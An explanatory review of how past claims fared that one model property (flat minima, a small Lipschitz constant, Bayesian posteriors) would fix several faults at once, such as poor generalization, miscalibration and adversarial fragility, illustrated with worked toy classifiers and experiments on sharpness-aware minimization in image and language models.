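# How past claims that one model property would solve many safety problems fared

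## What the claims say and how they can be tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, measures the network's error on a collection of examples (the loss) and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Much of the research on the claims below concerns classifiers, which are networks that score each possible class and choose the one with the highest score. Image classifiers have become very accurate since about 2012, but they still fail in ways that their accuracy on familiar data does not show.

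Since the 1990s, researchers have repeatedly made single-fix claims, which hold that giving a model one property will remedy several distinct faults. The candidates include a flat minimum, where the loss barely rises when the weights move slightly; a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output; and a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights in place of one fixed setting. If such a claim were fully true, it would save a lot of work, because most research has addressed the faults one at a time. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 image classifiers on nine qualities at once and knew of no earlier study with that breadth.

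### The faults

A model generalizes well when it performs well on data that wasn't used in its training. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the generalization gap as the expected loss over all the data the model could encounter, minus the average loss on the training examples. A network that has only memorized its examples has a large gap. But a small gap doesn't by itself mean that a model performs well, because a model that guesses at random on both training and new data has no gap.

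That definition assumes that new data resemble the old. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A model that copes better with one kind of shift may not cope better with another, so anyone claiming that a property protects against distribution shift has to say which kind. Hesse and colleagues tested models on familiar photographs with corruptions such as heavy compression or altered contrast, and separately on new kinds of image such as sketches and silhouettes. They reported each result as a fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy. Models trained on images paired with text scored 1.00 on the new kinds of image, against 0.56 for comparable standard models, but did no better than those models on corrupted photographs, scoring 0.60 against 0.62.

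A classifier is overconfident when the probability it assigns to its answers is higher than the share of them that are right. It is calibrated when the two match, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, giving larger bins more weight. Using this measure, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer one but much worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reviews earlier work which found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under distribution shift, so the faults also overlap.

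An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stress how odd it is that such examples exist, since random noise must be very strong to fool most networks, yet a tiny, well-chosen change is enough for almost any correctly classified input. A model that withstands typical disturbances can therefore still fail under the worst one. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial systems that answer questions about images, using only attack methods known for years, and they describe this kind of robustness as "largely unsolved".

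Opaque features are the hardest fault to measure, and no agreed score exists for them. A network computes many intermediate quantities, called features, and few of them match anything a person could name, so inspecting them rarely explains a decision. Hesse and colleagues left explainability out of their nine qualities because any score depends on the explanation method as well as the model. Claims about this fault so far rest on weaker evidence than claims about the other four.

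### Three strengths of claim

In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), Zhang, Lou and colleagues derive a mathematical trade-off between how tightly a model compresses its hard cases and how sensitive it is to its input. They use it to explain both adversarial examples in vision models and hallucination (fluent false statements) in language models, but they place the two faults at opposite ends of one scale. A strong correlation between the input and the gradient of the loss indicates fragility in images, while an unusually weak one indicates a risk of hallucination in prompts. Their interventions therefore lower the correlation for vision and raise it for language, so although one principle may explain both faults, no single setting of the property fixes both.

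Even when a claim does promise a remedy, it can mean three different things.

The property may simply correlate with the benefit, so that within some set of models, those with more of the property show less of the fault. Hesse and colleagues found that most of the qualities rise together across their 326 classifiers, with calibration the main exception. Such correlations are easy to find and easy to overinterpret, because a generally better model tends to be better at many things. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a large comparison of quantities that might predict generalization, warns that a measure can correlate strongly with generalization without capturing its cause.

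The property may instead cause the benefit, meaning that the fault shrinks when someone changes the property and holds the rest fixed. A single-fix claim requires at least this causal link, because a fix is an intervention. Correlations between finished models cannot establish the link, no matter how many models researchers compare.

The claim may instead be that the property is sufficient, meaning every model that has it lacks the fault. A single model with both the property and the fault would refute this claim.

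These claims can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A property can be a cause without being sufficient, because something else is also needed. It can also be sufficient without any visible correlation, if models that lack it do equally well by other means. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction for flat minima in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Their "strong hypothesis" is that flatness and generalization are highly correlated, which would suggest a causal link. Their "weak hypothesis" is that the flattest models generalize well, though sharp models may too.

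### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs and two weights is enough to show why the candidate properties look like a single property and how they differ. In this example, the weights are (3, 4) and the input is (1, 1), whose correct class is "positive". The classifier multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero.

The score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. The norm (length) of the weight vector is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a linear classifier this norm is the Lipschitz constant, so moving the input by one unit changes the score by at most 5, and by exactly 5 along the direction (3, 4). To flip the answer, an attacker must bring the score down to 0, which takes a move of at least 7/5 = 1.4. This is the distance from the input to the decision boundary and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The shortest route ends at (0.16, −0.12),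 where the score is zero. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a linear classifier always permits this exact calculation; for deep networks, the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant gives, up to a fixed factor, only a guaranteed minimum distance, called a certificate.

The logistic function turns the score into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁷), or about 0.999. The loss on this example is log(1 + e⁻⁷). Its curvature in the weights, a standard measure of sharpness, is greatest along the direction of the input, where it equals the confidence times one minus the confidence times the squared length of the input. This is 0.9991 × 0.0009 × 2, or about 0.0018. The input gradient of the score, which people draw as a picture to explain a decision, is the weight vector itself. It points along (0.6, 0.8), so the second input counts for somewhat more than the first.

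Turning the weights slightly towards (1, 1) while keeping their norm at 5 raises the score to 7.07, moves the boundary out to a distance of 1.41, increases confidence and reduces curvature. Someone who compared only classifiers of equal norm would therefore conclude that flatness, confidence and robustness are the same property.

Doubling the weights to (6, 8) breaks the pattern.

| Quantity | Weights (3, 4) | Weights (6, 8) |
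|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 14 |
| Lipschitz constant | 5 | 10 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Direction of the input gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Confidence | 0.9991 | 0.9999992 |
| Curvature of the loss in the weights | 0.0018 | 0.0000017 |

The doubled classifier gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. Its accuracy is the same, an attacker has to travel just as far, and the explanatory picture looks the same. Yet by its Lipschitz constant it is twice as sensitive, and by its curvature it is about a thousand times flatter. Whether it is overconfident depends on the data: if classifiers like this are right 999 times in 1,000 on such inputs, the original is well calibrated and the doubled one is not. (Confidence does change here. Networks with several layers allow a harsher trick, reparametrization, which changes sharpness while the function stays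 exactly the same.)

Ordinary training does something very close to doubling the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the norm of the weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to the one that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The norm grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling it means roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to about a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly growth of the norm, with the direction rotating slowly. Guo and colleagues saw the counterpart in deep networks. Once a network gets nearly every training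 example right, further training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, reverses this operation by dividing all the scores by one number, which they choose on held-out data. Dividing by 2 returns the doubled classifier's confidence to its original level. Scaling cannot change which class scores highest, so accuracy and the distance to the boundary stay the same. It therefore fixes overconfidence of this kind without making the model any less vulnerable to adversarial examples, and in this respect the two faults are separate even in a model with two weights.

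The example also helps separate the three strengths of claim. A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a distant boundary. Weights (0.4, −0.3) have norm 0.5, a tenth of the original, but the score is only 0.1, so the boundary is 0.2 away, a seventh of the original distance. If the score is held at 7, the distance is 7 divided by the norm, and a smaller norm does move the boundary farther away. The support vector machine, an older kind of linear classifier, uses this relationship by seeking the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) use this machine as a warning. One can prove a bound on its error that grows with the norm of its weights, and the bound may even match the real error. But the error does not depend on the norm, so rescaling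 the weights after training changes the bound without changing the error.

### The tests

This report relies mainly on five kinds of test. The easiest is to measure the property in another way and check whether the relation still holds, because a result that depends on the chosen definition is about that definition rather than the property. Plain curvature fell about a thousandfold when the weights doubled. Adaptive sharpness, which scales each disturbance to the size of the weight it disturbs, is less arbitrary, but in the linear example its small-disturbance version still falls about 270-fold. Andriushchenko and colleagues show the same sensitivity in a linear model with no training errors, and they repeat their measurements with the scores rescaled to a standard spread to remove the overall scale.

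A claim should also be tested on other architectures and datasets. Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as networks became larger and more accurate. In the much larger and newer collection of Hesse and colleagues, more accurate models tend to be better calibrated. Both findings can be correct, but neither holds in general. Averages hide this sort of reversal. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tried to control for it by comparing models that differ in a single training setting, then averaging over the comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues objected that a theory should not get credit for doing well on average, and looked for the setting in which each of 24 measures did worst. They used more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on two sets of small images. No measure beat a coin flip by this worst-case standard, and each one failed completely under some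 change of settings. The standard may be too severe for choosing a rule of thumb, but it suits a claim of cause or sufficiency.

The most direct way to test whether a fix works is to change the property itself. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) followed a small network through training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They saw calibration error and curvature on the training data rise and fall together. To test whether flatness causes good calibration, they trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat regions. Curvature stayed lower than under ordinary gradient descent, but calibration error peaked at about the same height. Two other methods, which limit movement along the steepest directions without aiming for a flat end point, reduced calibration error much more.

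They attribute the link between curvature and calibration error to a common cause, the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the winning class and the runner-up. For their theorems they use the correct class's score minus the best rival's, which is negative when the model errs. They average e⁻ᵐ over the examples, where m is that margin. With K classes and every training example classified correctly, calibration error lies between 1/K times and K − 1 times this average, and curvature cannot exceed a constant multiple of it, provided the scores are not too sensitive to the weights. The linear example has the same structure, since e⁻⁷, about 0.0009, is both the shortfall in confidence and half the curvature. The margins need not grow on test data, where some examples remain misclassified, and the link weakened there. For Muon, one of the two methods that worked best in training, the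 correlation between curvature and calibration error dropped from 0.63 on training data to −0.10 on test data. The experiment is small, and the theorem's upper limits may be loose, but the experiment is far more informative about cause than another survey of finished models would be.

Claims about adversarial examples need to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the attacker build it after the defence is fully specified, and likens this final check to scoring a model on test data. The linear example shows why a standard attack is not enough. If the original weights are tripled, the score becomes 21, and a program that computes the gradient of the loss from "confidence minus one" in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. An attack that follows this gradient leaves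 the input unchanged, so a careless evaluator would report that the model is robust. The boundary is still 1.4 away, and an attacker who follows the gradient of the score instead of the loss reaches it directly.

Real defences have failed for related reasons. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive evaluation, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence. An inventor's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it works, and an outsider's failure is stronger evidence. Certificates avoid this problem within their stated limits, because a proof covers every perturbation up to a given size, including those nobody has thought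 of.

The remaining test is larger scale, which can weaken a claim if the benefit vanishes in bigger models or if the fault disappears without the property. Hesse and colleagues found that more training data improved nearly every quality they measured, which leaves less for a special property to improve. But with more data, transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) became less resistant to adversarial examples, falling from 0.21 to 0.17 on the study's scale. Testing some properties also takes a lot of computation. Morosini and colleagues kept to small networks because measuring curvature repeatedly requires so much of it.

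### What counts as held

A claim has held if the benefit appears when researchers deliberately change the property and survives the other tests that apply, preferably when people who did not propose the claim do the testing. It has held within limits if this is true within a boundary that researchers can state, such as a type of perturbation, a family of models or a range of sizes. It has not held if changing the property brings no benefit, if a better attack removes the benefit, or if the relation between the two disappears or changes sign with new measurements or new models. The claim is open if nobody has run the deciding test. Not every test applies to every claim; an adaptive attack, for instance, is irrelevant to a claim that is only about calibration on ordinary data.

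The verdict also depends on how strong the claim is. For the linear classifier, a smaller Lipschitz constant does move the boundary farther away if the score stays fixed, but the stronger claim that a small Lipschitz constant guarantees a distant boundary is false.

Each property should be judged separately on whether it fixed the fault it was first meant to fix and whether it also helped with other faults. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find, did much better on the first test than on the second. Hesse and colleagues compared eleven standard models with adversarially trained counterparts. Resistance to two common attacks, which the method was designed to improve, rose from 0.12 to 0.52 as a fraction of ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on new kinds of image, measured the same way, rose only from 0.60 to 0.63, which was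 not statistically significant. Ordinary accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and calibration error tended to rise.

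## Flat minima, from 1994 to 2026

The earliest single-fix claim concerned the shape of the loss around a network's final weights. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber put it forward in a 1994 conference paper and developed it in a 1997 article, "Flat Minima". They argued that a network at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits than one at a sharp minimum, because its weights can be specified less precisely. Suppose each weight lies between −8 and 8. If the loss stays low only when a weight is specified in steps of 1/16, the weight can take 256 values and needs 8 bits. If steps of 1 are good enough, it can take 16 values and needs 4 bits. By the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, the network with the shorter description is likely to do better on new data, since a network that fits its examples with few bits has had little room to memorize them.

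The first evidence was modest. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm to search for flat minima, and it gave the smallest generalization gap on some two-class problems.

The idea became popular after 2016, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues used it to explain why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. Training usually averages the error over a small batch of examples before each change to the weights. Larger batches make better use of parallel hardware, but Keskar's group found that the resulting networks sat at sharper minima. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) gives the formula for sharpness, which takes the highest loss in a small box around the final weights, subtracts the loss at the centre,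 divides the result by one plus the loss at the centre, and multiplies by 100. If the loss is 0.1 at the centre and 0.65 at the worst point in the box, sharpness is 50.

The result was persuasive because of a simple picture in which the loss on new data is the training loss shifted slightly sideways. Such a shift raises the loss very little at the bottom of a wide valley, but a lot in a narrow one. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that there is no justification for assuming a sideways shift. If the two losses differ by irregular bumps instead, the flat minimum can have the larger gap between them. Keskar's correlation also had an obvious alternative explanation, because batch size may affect sharpness and generalization separately. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning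 Large Language Models* (2025) cites later work that linked sharpness to the ratio of learning rate (the size of each training step) to batch size.

### The reparametrization objection

A more basic problem is that two networks can compute the same function but differ in sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving those coming out can change the sharpness while leaving the network's output unchanged.

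The effect appears even in a network with one hidden unit, w₂·relu(w₁·x). If the training data is a single example, x = 1 with target y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error, every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function. At such a pair, the curvature is w₂² along the first weight and w₁² along the second, and the mixed second derivative is 1. The curvature in the steepest direction is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these second derivatives, which is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss from 0 to 0.005 in the first network and to 0.5 in the second.

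Dinh and colleagues proved that one can raise the top curvature of such a minimum without limit in this way. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. That measure fails differently, because the region is infinite around every minimum. In the example, it is a band along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that narrows as it runs outwards, but too slowly for its area to be finite. All minima are therefore equally flat by this measure, so it can't rank them.

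The construction refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalize badly, but two weaker claims could still be true. Flat minima might all generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. Sharpness might also correlate with error among the networks that training produces, since training may never reach weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1).

Several groups repaired the definition. The best-known repair is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. It scales each disturbance to the size of the weight, so in the example each second derivative is multiplied by the sizes of the two weights involved. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), all four entries of the matrix become 1 and the top curvature is 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the measure doesn't change under any reparametrization that only multiplies weights, and they check that this covers the main cases in modern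 image networks. The measure still depends on the overall scale of the scores, the problem shown by the linear classifier with doubled weights.

Sharpness also depends on whether one measures the average disturbance or the worst one. Andriushchenko and colleagues work through a simple linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. A model with coefficients (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), because its sum is 3 rather than 4.5. But it is sharper in the worst case, because its maximum is 3 rather than 1.5. Which measure predicts better depends on the data. A small sum is a good sign if the true relationship involves few inputs, and a small maximum is a good sign if it involves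 many, so even in a model this simple, no definition of sharpness can be right for all data.

### Large comparisons

The case for flatness still looked strong in 2019. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, sharpness-based measures correlated most strongly with generalization, though averaging the results hid the kind of failure that Dziugaite and colleagues later exposed. Both studies used small images and mostly older convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image.

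Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts error in larger, more modern networks. Their strong hypothesis was that sharpness and error correlate, and their weak one was that the flattest models do well. To favour both hypotheses, they compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training points. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which scores each pair of models +1 if the sharper one has the higher test error and −1 if it has the lower, then averages the scores. A value of 0.30 means that the sharper model has the higher test error in 65% of pairs.

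The first set was 56 vision transformers that another group had trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training runs differed in weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), in augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and in dropout and a related method, which switch off random parts of the network. Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there was plenty of variation for a good measure to predict. With the scores rescaled to a standard spread, sharpness separated the models trained with dropout from those trained without it, but error did not separate them in the same way. Without rescaling, sharpness was consistently negatively correlated with error, meaning that the flattest models tended to make the most errors, both on ordinary test images and on shifted ones such as sketches.

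The second set contained CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and 71 versions of it that others had fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. Sharpness didn't identify the best classifiers on ImageNet, but the sharper models did consistently better on three shifted test sets. The learning rate may explain this. A high rate during fine-tuning tends to produce a flatter model, but it also moves the weights farther from those of the original CLIP, whose much broader training had made it robust. When a high learning rate improves a model, as it can when a convolutional network is trained from scratch, its tendency to produce flatter models makes flatness look beneficial.

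The third set was 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. They did about equally well on ordinary test pairs but very differently on pairs designed to expose superficial rules of thumb. Error rates on one such group ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

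A defender of flatness could reply that many of these networks had not reached a minimum, so the measure reflected slope as well as curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, kept those with at most 1% training error, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among convolutional networks trained with the same augmentation. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For transformers it was as low as −0.68. The flattest models did not reliably have the lowest test error, and transformers whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same error.

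The correlation has therefore held for convolutional networks on small images when augmentation stays fixed, but not for neural networks in general. This is true even of adaptive sharpness, the version that answers Dinh's objection.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Making a network flatter may still be useful, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method that Morosini and colleagues tried, has become popular because it appears to make networks flatter. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020. SAM looks for weights whose loss is low even at the worst point within a small radius ρ. Finding that point exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it by computing the gradient at the current weights and moving a distance ρ uphill along it. It then computes a second gradient there, returns to the original weights, and uses the second gradient to take the ordinary downhill step.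 Computing two gradients per update roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

In the one-unit network, weights of (2, 0.6) give an output of 1.2, which is slightly too high, and a gradient of (0.12, 0.40). With ρ = 0.1, the uphill move reaches about (2.03, 0.70), where the output is 1.41 and the gradient is (0.29, 0.83). SAM subtracts a multiple of this second gradient from (2, 0.6). Ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a lopsided network stays lopsided. SAM with a small radius shrinks that quantity slightly at every update while the fit is imperfect, so the weights drift towards (1, 1), the flattest solution. This drift doesn't change the network's final function, so SAM can find a flatter solution without improving any predictions.

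SAM often does improve predictions in real image classifiers. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, ten times under each of several methods, with the same starting weights and order of examples. SAM raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 79.4% without augmentation, and from 88.6% to 90.8% with it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SAM raised accuracy from 53.0% to 55.6%. The baselines are weak because the experiment was meant to compare methods under equal conditions, not to maximize accuracy. But SAM lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.0% to 60.0%.

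SAM changes the whole course of training, not just how flat the final minimum is, so these gains do not prove that flatness helps.

### Three small networks

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked separately whether all the flattest networks generalize and whether SAM finds one that does. SAM's success had made the two questions easy to confuse. They used ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. The other 28 had no effect on the correct output. The networks were trained on 100 examples out of more than a billion possible inputs.

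In the simplest architecture, where the hidden units have no bias (a constant added before the relu), the answer to both questions is yes. Wen and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, among the networks that fit the training data, all of the flattest ones also do well on new inputs. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. SAM found a network that made no errors on the test set.

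Adding a bias breaks the guarantee. One can then build a network with a separate hidden unit for each training example, active for that example and inactive for every other input. This network memorizes the data and outputs zero for anything new, yet it is as flat as any network that fits the data. With squared error and a perfect fit, the total curvature (the sum over all directions) is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. For 30 inputs and targets of ±1, that squared length is at least 2√31, so the total curvature is at least 4√31, about 22.3. Both the memorizing network and a network with four active units that has learned the rule reach this lower bound, so one cannot tell them apart by flatness. In the experiments, SAM reached a flatter minimum than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data.

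In the last and strangest case, Wen and colleagues added a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activations to a fixed length. Memorizing networks and networks that have learned the rule can again both be as flat as possible, so flatness doesn't favor either kind. SAM still produced networks that had learned the rule, with nearly perfect accuracy.

The memorizing network refutes the claim that flatness is sufficient for generalization. The construction with biases works at any depth, so the result isn't limited to shallow networks, though the experiments are small and the task is artificial. The last case also weakens the usual inference from SAM's success, because SAM's good result there must come from something besides low sharpness. This conclusion doesn't require assuming that flatness is harmful.

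### Sharper networks that did better

Mason-Williams and colleagues found a more awkward result in ordinary image classifiers. They measured sharpness after training in three ways, two of which are unaffected by the layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues had exploited. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the Fisher–Rao norm, one of these two measures. A higher norm means a sharper minimum.

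| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.107 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 |

The plain network was the flattest by this measure but performed the worst. SAM, a method designed to find flat minima, produced a network about three times sharper. This can happen because SAM trains the network to keep its loss low after one particular uphill step, which doesn't ensure a low value on every global measure of sharpness.

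Greater sharpness doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Weight decay doubled the norm and left accuracy almost unchanged. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied SAM's radius, accuracy peaked at 83.5% with ρ = 0.25 and a norm of 8.7. At ρ = 0.5 the network was even sharper, with a norm of 14.8, but accuracy fell to 62.9%. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, SAM alone made ResNet-18 slightly flatter and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, as the original theory would predict.

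They suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. To test this, they generated points on two rings, one inside the other, and moved the rings closer together. All the networks classified every test point correctly, yet sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A network can therefore be sharp because its decision boundary has to pass close to the data, even if it hasn't memorized anything.

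The baselines may also look flat because the networks are very confident. As the linear classifier showed, high confidence makes the curvature of the usual classification loss nearly vanish. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Granziol, which found that networks with large weights and a tiny training loss can look deceptively flat, while regularized networks with smaller weights look sharper and generalize better. The plain ResNet-18 had a training loss of about 0.0001, so this effect probably made it look flatter. If so, the table shows a fault in the measures rather than a virtue of sharp minima. This still weakens the claim, because researchers had adopted these measures to defend it against the earlier objection.

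Some evidence favours flatness as a cause of generalization. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Han and colleagues of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes only much later. When Han's group prevented one measure of sharpness from falling during training, the network had trouble leaving the memorizing phase. This experiment intervened on sharpness directly, but in an unusual kind of training. The evidence that SAM is useful for image classifiers is much stronger than the evidence that it works by reducing sharpness.

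### Shifted data, attacks and calibration

Once flatness was accepted as an explanation for generalization, researchers extended it to other faults. If flat minima help because they tolerate a sideways shift in the loss, they might also help when the data changes, since that shifts the loss too. In 2021 Cha and colleagues proposed SWAD, which averages the weights from many points along a training run, and argued that it copes better with unfamiliar kinds of image because it finds flatter minima. Comparisons of finished models don't support that explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2021 study of small datasets in which sharpness did not correlate well with error under distribution shift, and among their own CLIP models, the sharper ones tended to have lower error under shift. SWAD, like SAM, may still be a good method.

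Flatness is at least mathematically linked to adversarial examples, as Chao Ma and Lexing Ying showed in 2021. The first layer of a network multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change in an input has the same kind of effect as a small change in those weights. If the output barely responds to the weights, it can't respond strongly to the input. More exactly, for a network that fits its data perfectly under squared error, the output's sensitivity to an input is at most its sensitivity to all the weights, multiplied by the norm of the first layer's weights and divided by the norm of the input.

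Chen and colleagues point out that the multiplying factor can make this bound too loose to be useful. In the one-unit network, the output changes by exactly 1 per unit of input for both weight settings, but the bound is 1.41 for weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). Their improved versions of the bound take all layers into account and extend to measures that reparametrization can't change. In 181 pretrained vision transformers, they found that sharper models tended to be more sensitive to their inputs.

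That is probably the best-supported of the wider claims, but it is narrower than resistance to attack. The bounds cover very small changes around training examples, and they leave out the margin, which determines how much change it takes to flip an answer. Stutz and colleagues reported in 2021 that flatness correlates with robustness to adversarial examples. That correlation would need the same scrutiny as the one between flatness and ordinary error.

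Calibration is the clearest case in which SAM's effects do not track flatness, the property meant to explain them. In the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, SAM lowered calibration error on test data in most settings, including many in which the network became sharper. Morosini and colleagues had found that, on training data, SAM kept curvature low without lowering the peak in calibration error. Together, these results suggest that flatness does not control calibration.

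### Language models

For a long time nearly all of this evidence came from small networks. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that sharpness studies typically use networks of about 10 million weights, because measuring curvature takes so much computation, and that the relation between curvature and the performance of large language models was still an open question. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* reports that this relation is also nearly unstudied for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes language models efficiently by training a small set of added weights.

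SAM itself transferred badly to language models. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) compared SAM with AdamW, the standard training algorithm, on language models trained from scratch to predict the next word. At the three sizes between 24 and 118 million weights, SAM gave a slightly higher loss on new text than AdamW, despite using twice the computation per step.

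Singh and colleagues trace the problem to the two ways SAM can reduce sharpness. It can make the network's outputs respond more smoothly to its weights, or it can alter the scores so that the loss itself is less curved. As in the linear classifier, the second route lets a model become flatter by becoming more confident, whether or not it is right. They found the two routes roughly balanced in vision transformers, but in language models the second dominated and the two tended to work against each other.

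They then changed the second step of SAM. Their version, Functional-SAM, uses the disturbed weights to calculate how the outputs respond to the weights, but takes the error signal from the undisturbed ones, which cuts out most of the incentive to manipulate confidence. Preconditioning, a further change, matches the size of the disturbance to the step that AdamW would take for each weight. These are the results for a model with 24 million weights:

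| Method | Loss on new text | Top curvature | Total curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

Plain SAM reduced the top curvature by about three quarters but produced the worst model. The best method had more than twice plain SAM's top curvature. Ranking by total curvature puts the three SAM variants in the correct order, but it also puts plain SAM ahead of AdamW, which did better. At 1.2 billion weights, the best method still beat AdamW, with a loss of 2.61 against 2.63. Both ran for the same number of steps, so the best method used about twice as much computation.

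As expected, flatness helps less here, because these models saw each piece of text only once, which leaves little room for their performance on training data and new data to differ. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) instead describes a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wide basins, while less noisy training finds deeper ones with lower loss.

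A different benefit of flatness has since appeared. Developers usually change a language model after its initial training. They fine-tune it, which can make it forget earlier abilities, and often quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reasoned that because both operations move the weights, a flatter model should be damaged less. To a first approximation, the original loss rises by half the squared distance the weights move, multiplied by the curvature in that direction.

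The reparametrization objection does not apply to this use, because noise and fine-tuning act on the actual weights, not on the function they compute. The one-unit network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight raises its expected loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and by about 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

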